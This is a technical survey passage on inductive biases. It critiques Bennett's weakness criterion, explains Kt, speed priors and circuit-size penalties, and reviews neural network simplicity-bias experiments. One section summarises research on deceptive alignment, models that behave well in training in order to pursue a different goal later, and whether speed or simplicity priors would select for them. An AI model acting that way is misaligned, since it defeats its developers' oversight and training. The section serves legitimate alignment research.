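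This conclusion doesn't follow, because having enough completions is only a precondition for generalising. The hypothesis most likely to meet it isn't necessarily the one most likely to generalise. The empty statement, which contains no facts and rules nothing out, always has enough completions, but it fits only tasks in which every possible decision is correct. Bennett nevertheless assigns it a probability of 1 of generalising when the learner has no data, arguing that the best hypothesis without information is to assume nothing.

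### A third hypothesis and the partial statements

Bennett lists {z} and {j, k} as the only hypotheses that fit the artificial task, but {j} fits too. It permits both correct decisions and excludes ebcdk, which doesn't contain j. It has five completions, so it is weaker than {j, k}, and it is as short as {z}. The weakest hypothesis is one of the two shortest, so the example shows only that weakness can be used to choose between equally short hypotheses.

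Adding b to afcdj repairs the example. This would make afcdj a second wrong decision in the situation {a, b}, and {j} would no longer fit because it would permit that decision. {z} would then be the only fitting hypothesis with one fact, and {j, k} would be the weakest. So the shortest and the weakest hypotheses can differ, as Bennett says.

But they can differ only if we leave partial statements out of the count. Bennett defines a statement as any set of facts that can be true together, which includes {z}, {j, k} and {a, b, z}, none of which is among the six listed. Counting every partial statement gives {z} 112 completions and {j, k} 77, which reverses their order. {z} and {j, k} also no longer fit the same task, because {z} permits {a, b, z}, a completion of {a, b}, and {j, k} does not.

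If partial statements count as decisions and every situation has at least one correct decision, the weakest fitting hypothesis is always the shortest. Take two fitting hypotheses, h and h′, and any situation s. Since h permits some correct completion of s, the facts in s and h can all be true together, so s and h combined form a statement. That statement completes s and h permits it, so it is a correct decision. Then h′ must permit it too, which means that every fact in h′ is already in s or in h. The same holds with h and h′ swapped, so the two can differ only in facts that every situation contains. Removing those facts leaves a single hypothesis that fits and is contained in all the others, so it is both the shortest and the weakest.

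Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), repeats the proofs and the example. In it, Bennett recalls expecting the two criteria to be equivalent and being astounded when the experiments showed otherwise. That expectation was right under the definitions as written, but the criteria differ when only complete statements count as decisions, as in the list of six and in the experiment.

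### What counts as a task

Even with that restriction, the first proof has a problem with how it counts. Its formula gives {j} a probability of 1 of generalising, since {j} permits all three outside completions. Now suppose the parent task adds one new situation, {a, f}, which has two completions, afcdj and afchjk. Either, both or neither could be correct:

| Correct completions of {a, f} | Hypothesis that permits exactly these |
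| --- | --- |
| neither | {z} |
| only afcdj | none of the three |
| only afchjk | {j, k} |
| both | {j} |

If the four cases are equally likely, {z}, {j, k} and {j} each have a 1/4 chance of generalising, not 1/8, 1/2 and 1. {j} permits both afcdj and afchjk, so it is wrong whenever either is incorrect.

The same reasoning applies to every task. Once the new situations are fixed, a hypothesis permits one set of decisions, and it is right only if that set is correct. Each fitting hypothesis therefore generalises to exactly one parent task for each possible set of new situations. If all parent tasks are equally likely, all fitting hypotheses are equally likely to generalise, however weak or strong they are, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

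In the thesis, Bennett credits the researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out a related error, which Bennett calls significant. The original proof miscounted the tasks. The corrected proof treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct decisions, even if their situations differ, because Bennett considers such tasks to have the same goal in different circumstances. The number of non-equivalent parents to which a hypothesis generalises is then 2ᵏ, as in the original formula.

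But a hypothesis can fit one of two "equivalent" tasks and fail the other. Suppose again that afchjk is the only correct new decision. If the new situation is {a, f, h}, afchjk is its only completion, and {j} fits. If the new situation is {a, f}, {j} also permits the wrong decision afcdj, so it fails. The corrected proof counts these as a single task to which {j} generalises. In effect, it penalises a hypothesis for forbidding correct decisions but not for permitting wrong ones, so the most permissive hypothesis wins.

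In the thesis, Bennett defends the uniform distribution as the assumption that adds least, since any other would add an unnecessary value judgement. An earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, says that the environment is impartial between goals. But impartiality doesn't determine what we should be impartial about. Weakness is optimal if we treat all sets of correct decisions as equally likely, but irrelevant if we treat all tasks as equally likely. The proof therefore depends entirely on which distribution we choose, and that choice is as much of a commitment as the choice of a language for writing programs.

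That commitment can be reasonable for some problems. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) applies the formalism to living organisms. An organism's situations are those in which it can still survive and reproduce, and its correct decisions are all the behaviours that keep it able to do so. There are usually many correct decisions, and the organism needs only one. A policy that rules out too much may leave it with nothing to do in a new situation, whereas it still has a chance of acting well if its policy permits too much. Permitting a wrong decision is worse when the situation is more dangerous.

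### Fact counts and program lengths

The argument also has limited force against Kolmogorov complexity, because Bennett measures the description length of a statement by counting its facts. A hypothesis that lists a hundred facts in a regular pattern has a length of 100, even if a very short program could print the list. A single fact has a length of 1, even if computing whether it holds takes a huge program.

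Anyone who uses the universal prior also rejects the assumption that all tasks, or all sets of correct decisions, are equally likely. Under the universal prior, the most probable hypothesis that fits the data is the one with the shortest program, however many possibilities it permits. A proof that assumes a uniform distribution can't refute this, because the disagreement is about which distribution to assume.

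### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett's experiment compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, with four bits for two input numbers from 0 to 3 and four bits for their sum or product. There are 16 possible inputs, so each task had 16 correct strings.

In each trial, the program picked one of the eight positions and deleted the bit there from every string. The resulting 7-bit strings were the situations, and the correct decision was to restore the missing bit. The program then chose some of the 16 strings at random as training examples and computed two hypotheses that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. Bennett counted a hypothesis as generalising only if the completions it permitted for all the situations were exactly the 16 correct strings. There were between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. The table gives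 the share of trials in which each kind of hypothesis generalised:

| Training examples | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

With 14 examples, the differences are far larger than the margins of error, which are about 10 percentage points for addition and 5 or 6 for multiplication. With 6 examples, the results for addition are indistinguishable. The weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest, and the factor of 5 comes from the two lowest rates in the table, 5% and 1%. Two later papers, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), report this as an improvement of 110–500%. The improvement is 10–400%, since a rate that is 110%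 of another is only 10% higher.

Bennett also measured the average share of the 16 correct strings that each hypothesis permitted. For addition with 10 examples, this was 91% for the weakest hypotheses and 69% for the shortest. This measure favours weak hypotheses by design because it doesn't penalise wrong strings, so a hypothesis that permitted every string would score 100%. The rates in the table avoid this bias because any hypothesis that permits a wrong string counts as a failure.

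It is less clear why the weakest hypotheses did so well. The paper says that the possible statements were all the expressions about the eight bits in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with "and", "or" and "not". Taken literally, that includes the expression "any string except the wrong answers to the training examples". This expression fits the training examples, and no other hypothesis that fits them is weaker. But it permits both values of the missing bit in every new situation, so on addition it would generalise in 0% of trials unless the training examples covered all 16 strings. The reported rate of 68% suggests that the program searched a narrower set of expressions. If so, the success was partly due to whatever narrowed the set.

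The experiment also can't confirm a theorem about uniformly distributed tasks, because it tested only addition and multiplication, two very orderly functions among an enormous number of possible ones. It does show that counting completions worked better than counting facts on these two problems in one small language.

Bennett's one example from a larger system is the Apperception Engine, built by Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind. It explains sequences by finding logical rules that apply to all objects of a kind, and its hypotheses often generalise. Bennett suggests they do so because such universal rules are weak. But as Bennett notes, the engine's designers also tailored its language to the sequences. Nobody has separated the two effects. Bennett leaves how to maximise weakness in a neural network to future research.

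### Rules that give one answer for every input

The teacher's strings provide another test. Suppose we loosely treat the strings that a rule accepts as the possibilities it permits. Rule C accepts every string of even length that starts with a and ends with b. Among strings of up to eight letters, it permits 85, while Rule A permits 4 and Rule B permits 3, so Rule C is the weakest of the three.

The weakest rule that fits, however, rejects only a, b, ba, aab and abb and accepts the other 505 strings. It lists the rejected examples just as Rule B lists the accepted ones. If the teacher had in mind a's followed by the same number of b's, this rule is wrong about 501 of the 510 strings, Rule C about 81 and Rule B about 1. Among these three, the weaker the rule, the more strings it gets wrong. Swapping the words "accept" and "reject" would make Rule B the weakest rule that fits, although the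 problem would be the same.

A stricter translation treats both labels alike. A complete statement then consists of a string and one of the two labels, so the 510 strings give 1,020 complete statements. Rules A, B and C each assign exactly one label to every string, so each permits exactly 510 complete statements. Weakness can't separate hypotheses that give exactly one output per input, because they all permit as many complete statements as there are inputs.

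The weakest hypothesis under this translation keeps the eight labels the teacher gave and allows either label for every other string. It permits 8 + 2 × 502 = 1,012 complete statements. It accurately summarizes what the examples prove, but using it to label a new string is no better than tossing a coin.

In a 2024 comment on *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Gabriel Simmons raised the related worry that the framework might not handle problems with several classes. In his thesis, Bennett adopts a solution that Simmons had also mentioned, which is to add a fact that names the class, so that a correct decision includes the correct class. This makes it possible to express such problems, but it is the same translation that gives Rules A, B and C 510 complete statements each, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

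In the thesis, Bennett also compares weakness to a principle from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who argue that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so models of hard tasks tend to converge on the true mechanism. Bennett reasons that adding data until only one solution is left amounts to finding the weakest one, so a learner can skip the extra data and choose the weakest at once. But more data lead to the weakest hypothesis only if that hypothesis is right. If the teacher rejects abab, for example, this eliminates Rule C and leaves Rule A, which is less weak by the looser count.

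### How weakness depends on the vocabulary

Weakness is appealing partly because, unlike program length, it doesn't seem to depend on the choice of machine. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, says that weakness is "representation-invariant" and doesn't need a privileged encoding. This is true in one sense, because once we have fixed the list of complete statements, the number that a hypothesis permits doesn't depend on how we write the hypothesis. Rule C permits 85 strings whether we describe it by a regular expression or by a grammar.

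But the vocabulary determines the list of possibilities. Suppose the vocabulary has the colour words "blue", "red" and "yellow". The hypothesis that a hidden ball is blue permits one possibility, and the hypothesis that it is red or yellow permits two. If someone replaces "blue" with "navy", "turquoise" and "sky blue", the first hypothesis permits three possibilities and becomes the weaker of the two. Bennett's 2023 definition makes this dependence explicit by defining a statement's weakness within a chosen vocabulary.

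Changing the vocabulary cannot reverse which of two hypotheses is weaker when one permits everything the other does and more. Rule C accepts every string that Rule A accepts, so C is at least as weak as A in any vocabulary. Most pairs of hypotheses are not related this way, and which one is weaker can depend on how finely the vocabulary divides the possibilities.

### Why short hypotheses often generalise anyway

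Short hypotheses often predict well, which is puzzling if length has nothing to do with generalisation. Bennett addressed this in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, the 2024 follow-up to the proofs.

The sequel first considers an unlimited vocabulary, which contains every possible fact. For every statement, this vocabulary has a single fact that is true in exactly the same states. For example, the fact "both j and k" could replace {j, k}. Every hypothesis therefore has an equivalent of length 1, so description length can't distinguish between hypotheses. (This again requires counting only complete statements, because {j, k} and its one-fact equivalent have different partial completions.) Bennett concludes that complexity is an illusion created by the vocabulary.

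Real vocabularies are limited because a bounded physical system can hold only a finite amount of information, so some hypotheses can be stated with one fact while others need many. Bennett argues that the processes that shape vocabularies tend to make weak hypotheses short to state. Engineers design programming languages to be versatile within their purpose, and natural selection favours organisms that can adapt to new situations. In both cases the vocabulary has to stay small, because each added fact greatly increases the number of statements to search through. The efficient solution is to make the most versatile constraints the easiest to express.

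On this account, weakness causes generalisation, and it also leads engineers and evolution to give weak hypotheses short forms. Length and generalisation are therefore correlated, although neither affects the other. Bennett compares this to how people who ride in ambulances are more likely to die than other people, mostly because serious injuries lead to both.

The general idea is plausible, but the argument is informal and includes no measurements. The sequel's only worked example has a vocabulary of two facts, a and b, in which {a} and {b} are both shorter and weaker than {a, b}. The same holds in any vocabulary where the two facts can be true separately, because removing a fact from a statement always shortens it and never removes completions. Bennett's definitions therefore guarantee some correlation between shortness and weakness, which doesn't need to be explained by engineering or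 evolution.

The explanation also doesn't depend on weakness. If people give short names to whatever has been useful, then short hypotheses in their language will tend to do well on similar problems, whether or not they are weak. Python has a short command for sorting a list because programmers often need to sort lists. This supports preferring short hypotheses in a language shaped by experience, but gives no reason to expect short hypotheses to do well in the language of an arbitrary universal machine. Bennett's 2025 survey likewise treats the preferences for short and weak hypotheses as compatible, and the thesis accepts that choosing simple hypotheses may help someone who can't find the weakest.

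### Follow-up work

No independent group seems to have repeated the arithmetic experiment or compared weakness with description length on other problems. Most later publications that report the result are Bennett's own, including *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, his thesis, and its two-page summary *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025). The most specific outside criticisms on record are Belrose's correction and Simmons's comment.

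Other researchers have started to adapt Bennett's definition of weakness. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (2026) generalises it to "quantale weakness", which in its simplest form counts the pairs of objects that a hypothesis doesn't tell apart. The paper describes a hypothesis with high weakness as simpler or more general in the sense of Occam's razor, whereas Bennett presented weakness as an alternative to the razor.

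The new count can also reverse the old order. Rule A accepts 4 of the 510 strings and rejects the other 506, and it doesn't distinguish between strings in the same group. That makes 4² + 506² = 256,052 undistinguished pairs (counting each order separately, and each string paired with itself). Rule B has 257,058 and Rule C has 187,850. By this measure Rule B, the memorised list, is the weakest of the three and Rule C is the strongest, although Rule C is the weakest by the number of strings accepted.

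## Penalties on running time and circuit size

Neither program length nor weakness reflects how much computation is needed to apply a hypothesis. A 1,000-bit program has the same Kolmogorov complexity, K, whether it answers at once or after a billion years. Several other measures penalise running time, and the size of the penalty can determine whether a short rule or a memorised table scores better.

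### Levin's Kt

Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit.

The logarithm in Kt makes sense because Kt measures how long it takes to find a program and run it. Suppose a search runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share of about 2^(−|p|) of the available time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^(|p|) × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t.

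Suppose two hypotheses fit the same data. One is a program of 1,000 bits that takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. The other is a table of 5,000 bits that takes 2⁵ steps, or 32, to look up an answer. Here is how they compare under different charges:

| What the measure counts | Short program | Table | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length only (K) | 1,000 | 5,000 | program |
| Length + log₂(steps) (Kt) | 1,020 | 5,005 | program |
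| Length + 0.01 bits per step | 11,486 | 5,000 | table |
| Steps only | 1,048,576 | 32 | table |

Kt favours the program over the table, as K does, unless the program runs for more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ steps, which no physical computer could do. With a fixed penalty per step, the table scores better once the penalty exceeds about 0.004 bits. The data don't determine the penalty, so a preference for "short and fast" programs is incomplete until someone sets it.

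Kt's one clear advantage over K is that a program can compute it. Once a search has found a program whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is k, any better program must have fewer than k bits and finish in fewer than 2ᵏ steps. That leaves a finite number of programs to check, though usually far too many in practice.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). The universal prior gives some of its weight to outputs that take an immense time to compute, which Schmidhuber considered unreasonable. He instead postulated that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

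The speed prior that follows from this postulate uses a search in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The prior gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i), and it gives each program that produces x in that phase a further weight of 2^(−|p|). In the example, the short program first finishes in phase 1,020 and the table in phase 5,005.

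Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that a program's total weight in Schmidhuber's prior is about

2^(−2|p|) / t.

A program's length counts twice, because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also gets less weight within that phase. A proposed variant based directly on Kt weights each program p by 2^(−|p|) / t, where |p| is its length and t is its running time, so length counts only once.

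Schmidhuber's speed prior can prefer a slower program far more strongly than the universal prior does. In the example, the universal prior favours the short, slower program over the table by 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ to 1, the Kt variant by 2³⁹⁸⁵ to 1, and Schmidhuber's prior by 2⁷⁹⁸⁵ to 1. *The New AI* (2003) describes the speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing objects instead of the shortest, which is misleading for cases like this and accurate only in the long run. If one program's running time grows faster than another's as the sequence gets longer, the slower program's share of the weight eventually falls to zero, whatever the programs' lengths.

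Filan and colleagues also proved that speed priors can predict well. If some program generates a sequence of length n in polynomial time, a predictor based on either prior makes at most a constant multiple of log n errors on it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They proved a similar guarantee for sequences with random noise, but only for the Kt variant.

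Speed priors still take a great deal of computation to use. Filan and colleagues' methods for approximating them take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the Kt variant. No method can approximate them in polynomial time for every sequence. The reason is similar to Putnam's argument against computable substitutes for Solomonoff's predictor. If a polynomial-time method existed, a program could use it to generate in polynomial time a sequence on which every prediction is wrong, but the predictor should make few errors on any sequence generated that quickly.

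### Circuit size

A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate combines two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A loop in a program adds to the program's length only once, but adds to its running time with every repetition. A circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition, so its size reflects both the amount of calculation and the amount of stored information.

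Penalizing circuit size can reverse a lookup table's advantage. Suppose the correct rule accepts a string of 20 bits if it contains an odd number of 1s, and the training data include 5,000 accepted strings. A table that accepts only those 5,000 strings also fits the data. Looking up a string takes roughly as many steps as counting its 1s, so a penalty on running time barely distinguishes the table from the rule. But the lookup reads only a few of the stored entries, while a circuit for the table needs gates for all of them, so a penalty on circuit size favors the rule.

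The correct rule takes 19 gates, whereas almost every table of 5,000 strings with an odd number of 1s needs more than 1,000, so a penalty on circuit size rejects the table. In a circuit of up to 1,000 gates, 24 bits are enough to describe each gate, 10 for each of its two inputs and 4 for its type. There are therefore fewer than 2²⁴⁰⁰¹ such circuits, but more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the 5,000 strings. A penalty on depth separates the rule from the table much less, because the rule has a depth of 5 and the table needs at most 18.

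A penalty on circuit size doesn't always favor the short program. If the 1,000-bit program's answers can't be computed any faster, writing out its 2²⁰ steps as a circuit could take millions of gates. The 5,000-bit table would need about 15,000 gates at most, so the penalty would again favor the table.

### Time and memory for the three rules

The rules for the teacher's strings also differ in the resources they need. The table shows the memory each needs to check a string of n letters in one pass, and the approximate time on a simple machine whose only working memory, apart from a fixed number of internal states, is the tape that holds the string:

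| Rule | Memory for one pass | Steps with one tape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: a's, then equally many b's | about log₂ n bits, to count the a's | n log₂ n |
| B: the memorised list | 3 bits (8 states) | at most 7 |
| C: even length, from a to b | 3 bits (5 states) | n |

For Rule A, the one-tape machine sweeps across the string repeatedly. On each sweep it checks whether the numbers of remaining a's and b's are both odd or both even, then crosses out every second a and every second b. With a second tape, it could copy the a's and match them against the b's in about n steps. Running time therefore depends on the choice of machine, as description length does.

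The comparison also depends on the input. Adding the logarithm of the running time for a six-letter string to the length of each rule's grammar gives about 28 for A (24 + 4) and 51 for B (48 + 3). But A's running time grows with the string while B's doesn't, so B, the memorised list, has the lower total from about five million letters onwards. If the penalty is instead 0.01 bits per step, B has the lower total from about 300 letters. Anyone who penalises running time must therefore decide which inputs to time and whether to use the average or the worst case.

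Circuit size ranks the rules in yet another order. For strings of exactly 20 letters, Rule B needs no gates because it rejects them all. Rule C needs one gate, which checks the first and last letters. Rule A, which most people consider right and which has the shortest grammar, needs 19 because it has to check every letter.

### When to stop looking for a shorter description

Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, so a learner also has to decide when to stop searching. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) prove in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the right decision depends on the prior. They describe a string in two parts: a model, which is a set of strings that includes it, and a number that identifies the string within that set. A breakthrough happens when a more complex model makes the total description shorter.

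Suppose a learner has tried all models of up to t bits, the last breakthrough came at m bits, and the best total description so far has k bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors over strings. The length prior depends only on how long the string itself is, the algorithmic prior is the universal prior, and the speed prior is Schmidhuber's. When k is much larger than t, they find:

| Prior | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if one comes |
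| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | about 2^(−(t−m)) | about 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | about k − t − 1 times as high | about half of k − t |
| Speed | about zero | about half of k − t |

The first chance is accurate only up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. Under the length and algorithmic priors, the time since the last breakthrough matters most, and each additional bit of model complexity without progress halves the chance of another breakthrough. If k − t is 101, another breakthrough is about 100 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the average saving is about 2,500 times as large.

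The speed prior's implication that the learner should stop at once is partly an artefact of measuring effort with the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the speed prior would leave more hope of progress with realistic running times. The proofs also assume that the string comes from the prior in question, so they can't show which prior suits real data.

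### Models that only appear to comply

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have applied these measures to a choice between two models that both get a perfect score in training. One pursues the intended goal. The other has a different goal but behaves well during training because it expects this to let it pursue its own goal later. Which one training produces therefore depends on the inductive bias.

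Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that the deceptive model is simpler but slower than the honest one. He divides a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal, and assumes that both models need the same knowledge and planning. The honest model must contain the intended goal or a reliable way of identifying it, and a more complicated goal takes more bits to specify. The deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, because it can use its knowledge to work out what its trainers want. This extra reasoning makes it slower to run, so a preference for fast programs favours the honest model, even though a preference for short ones favours the deceptive model.

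The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated both effects in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). If a network performs up to 10,000 successive steps per input and the decision to play along takes ten, that decision uses about 0.1% of the deceptive model's computation. Representing a concept such as honesty might take at most 0.0001% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra running time outweighs the reduction in length, but that both effects could be too small to matter.

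Comparing these percentages assumes that a given share of the computation matters about as much as the same share of the parameters. Under Kt, going from 10,000 steps to 10,010 adds only 0.0014 bits, so the deceptive model would score better if its goal were even one bit shorter. With a high enough penalty per step, the honest model would score better. The size of this penalty also decided between the short program and the table.

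*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) proposes to set the size of the speed penalty through training. Developers would start with a network that can make only a few passes over each input, and allow more only if it can't learn the task. The honest model should succeed first, because the deceptive one needs extra running time to work out the intended goal. A deceptive model could save that time by storing the intended goal, but it would then contain everything the honest model has, plus its own goal and a test for whether training is over.

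The proposal assumes that working out the goal takes long enough to matter, and that developers raise the limit in small enough steps to notice. The post accepts that a model with a memory that persists between tasks could do the reasoning once and reuse it. A commenter objected that real networks may not have a general planning procedure that different goals can be inserted into.

Hubinger's main objection is that fast models generalise badly. In an experiment, translation models just large enough to fit the training data had the highest test error, and larger ones did better. This is weak evidence about speed because the experiment varied the size of the network's internal representation, which changes the total amount of calculation but not the number of successive steps. The 2022 proposal replies that a moderate penalty on running time may do little harm and lets developers train on more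 examples.

The fastest program is not necessarily safe either. Hubinger has argued that if a circuit must handle enough different tasks, the smallest one may contain a learning procedure that finds a new model for each task, since storing every solution would take more gates. This procedure might not select for small circuits itself. If it selects for short programs, and the shortest program for some task is deceptive, the smallest circuit will produce deceptive behaviour on that task. The proof depends on conditions that nobody has shown to hold for real tasks.

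Nora Belrose argues that the universal, speed and circuit priors do not apply to networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, so it never chooses between programs of different lengths or speeds. Hubinger replied that one can restrict such priors to programs of a fixed size, and that K captures some facts about how networks generalise, though it is clearly wrong about others.

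Belrose's point is strongest for running time. In a standard network, every setting of the weights takes the same number of steps, so running time can't distinguish between models that fit the data equally well. It can matter only as a limit, if steps spent on deception leave too few for the task. Time can vary, however, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Hubinger suggests that rewarding short reasoning would favour models that are fast on average, which might remove deception on easy inputs but not on those that need long reasoning anyway. Belrose's point is less clear for description length, because different weights in the same network can implement rules with short or long descriptions, and theorems connect small weights to short programs in some networks.

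## Which kind of simplicity neural networks prefer

Training a network ends at one of many possible settings of its weights. To see which functions training is likely to reach, researchers look at how common each function is among those settings before training.

### Drawing the weights at random

The method has three steps:

1. Draw all the weights at random, usually from a normal distribution (the bell curve), as people do at the start of training.
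2. Run the network on every possible input and record the outputs, which together identify the function.
3. Repeat many times, and compare how often each function comes up with an estimate of its complexity.

The frequencies approximate a prior P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. A network "prefers" f only in the sense that P(f) is high.

For a single neuron with two binary inputs, we can calculate the prior over functions exactly. The neuron outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and b, w₁ and w₂ come independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. A uniform choice among the 16 functions of two bits would give each a probability of 6.25%. Although nobody designed the neuron to favour constant functions, it computes "always 0" 27.7% of the time and "always 1" equally often. It computes "both inputs are 1"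 only 1.5% of the time, and never computes "exactly one input is 1", because no weights produce that function.

Mingard and colleagues applied the method to the functions of seven bits described earlier, of which there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Their network had ten layers of 40 neurons, enough to compute any of these functions, and they drew its weights 100 million times. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its outputs as a string of 128 bits, with the inputs in a fixed order, and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low for strings that often repeat earlier passages.

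Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. If K̃(f) is the Lempel-Ziv estimate, the probabilities stayed roughly below a limit that falls exponentially:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. The limit works in one direction only. A complex function can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare.

### Two networks with different preferences

Earlier studies had found the same preference, but couldn't show that it was the reason networks predict well, because nobody knew how to change it much. Mingard and colleagues changed it through σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. Their neurons used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. As σ_w rises, such a network becomes chaotic, which means that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simple functions weakens. (In networks of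 ReLU neurons, which output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, σ_w makes hardly any difference.)

They trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually settled on one more complex than the target.

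Another experiment used the same 100 training examples for two kinds of network with the same structure, with 10,000 samples of each kind. Both kinds fitted the data perfectly, but networks with σ_w = 1 found only functions with a complexity of about 70 or less, while networks with σ_w = 8 found only functions with a complexity of about 70 or more.

The network with σ_w = 8 still strongly prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. (They had to estimate this because the probability is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, too small to observe in 100 million draws.) It predicts badly anyway because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

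2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1 the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. With α = 0.9, a single function of complexity 100 is 2⁷² times less likely than one of complexity 20, but the functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found that the total was nearly the same at every level for σ_w = 1, while for σ_w = 8 almost all of it went to complex functions. A preference for simplicity is therefore enough only if it halves a function's probability for roughly every extra bit of complexity. A much stronger preference could make complex targets hard to find, but Mingard and colleagues found no way to strengthen it and test this.

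The results so far could still be due to the training method. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from the prior alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending at f after m examples is roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε(f))ᵐ,

where ε(f) is the share of inputs on which f differs from the target. The second factor is the chance that f survives all m examples. They grouped functions by complexity and approximated this factor using the five most accurate functions at each level. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w and three different targets. This is good evidence that, in these small networks, the preference comes mostly from how weights map to functions and not from gradient descent.

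They present this as an answer to why large networks generalise at all. Training methods and architecture may matter more for the separate question of why one network does better than another, for example why accuracy ranged from 50% to 86% among the four networks that fitted CIFAR10 perfectly.

### Photographs, numbers and text

For images, Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the data, because nobody can list a network's outputs for every possible image. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, or on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR10, until the networks fit every training label. The test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which make these networks more chaotic. Random weights with σ_w = 2 also produced complex functions much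 more often than weights with σ_w = 1. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler networks shrank, as it had for the functions of seven bits. The evidence from images is less direct because these networks were too large for the calculation that had predicted the results of training on seven-bit functions.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for a similar preference in language models, which give a probability to each possible next piece of a text. They tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on number sequences generated by small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for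 a formula that produces it. Among sequences of equal length, the probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also drew random weights for GPT-2, an earlier model, and had each untrained network generate one sequence of ten binary symbols. Here they measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 2 or less. Untrained networks nevertheless generated simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and this bias was stronger in trained networks.

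In a third experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a picture, with one pixel per column, and trained small image networks on the pictures. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Error bounds based on the networks' compressed size came close to their actual test error.

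These experiments measure several kinds of simplicity. For example, the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 has a short formula but never repeats, while a repeated block of arbitrary digits usually has no short formula. The experiments establish preferences for repetition, small formulas and widely spaced class boundaries, but they don't establish one general preference for short programs. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that the preferences of GPT-like models can't match program length exactly, because these models do a limited amount of computation for each output and so can't carry out many short algorithms that need long loops.

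### What a compressor can stand in for

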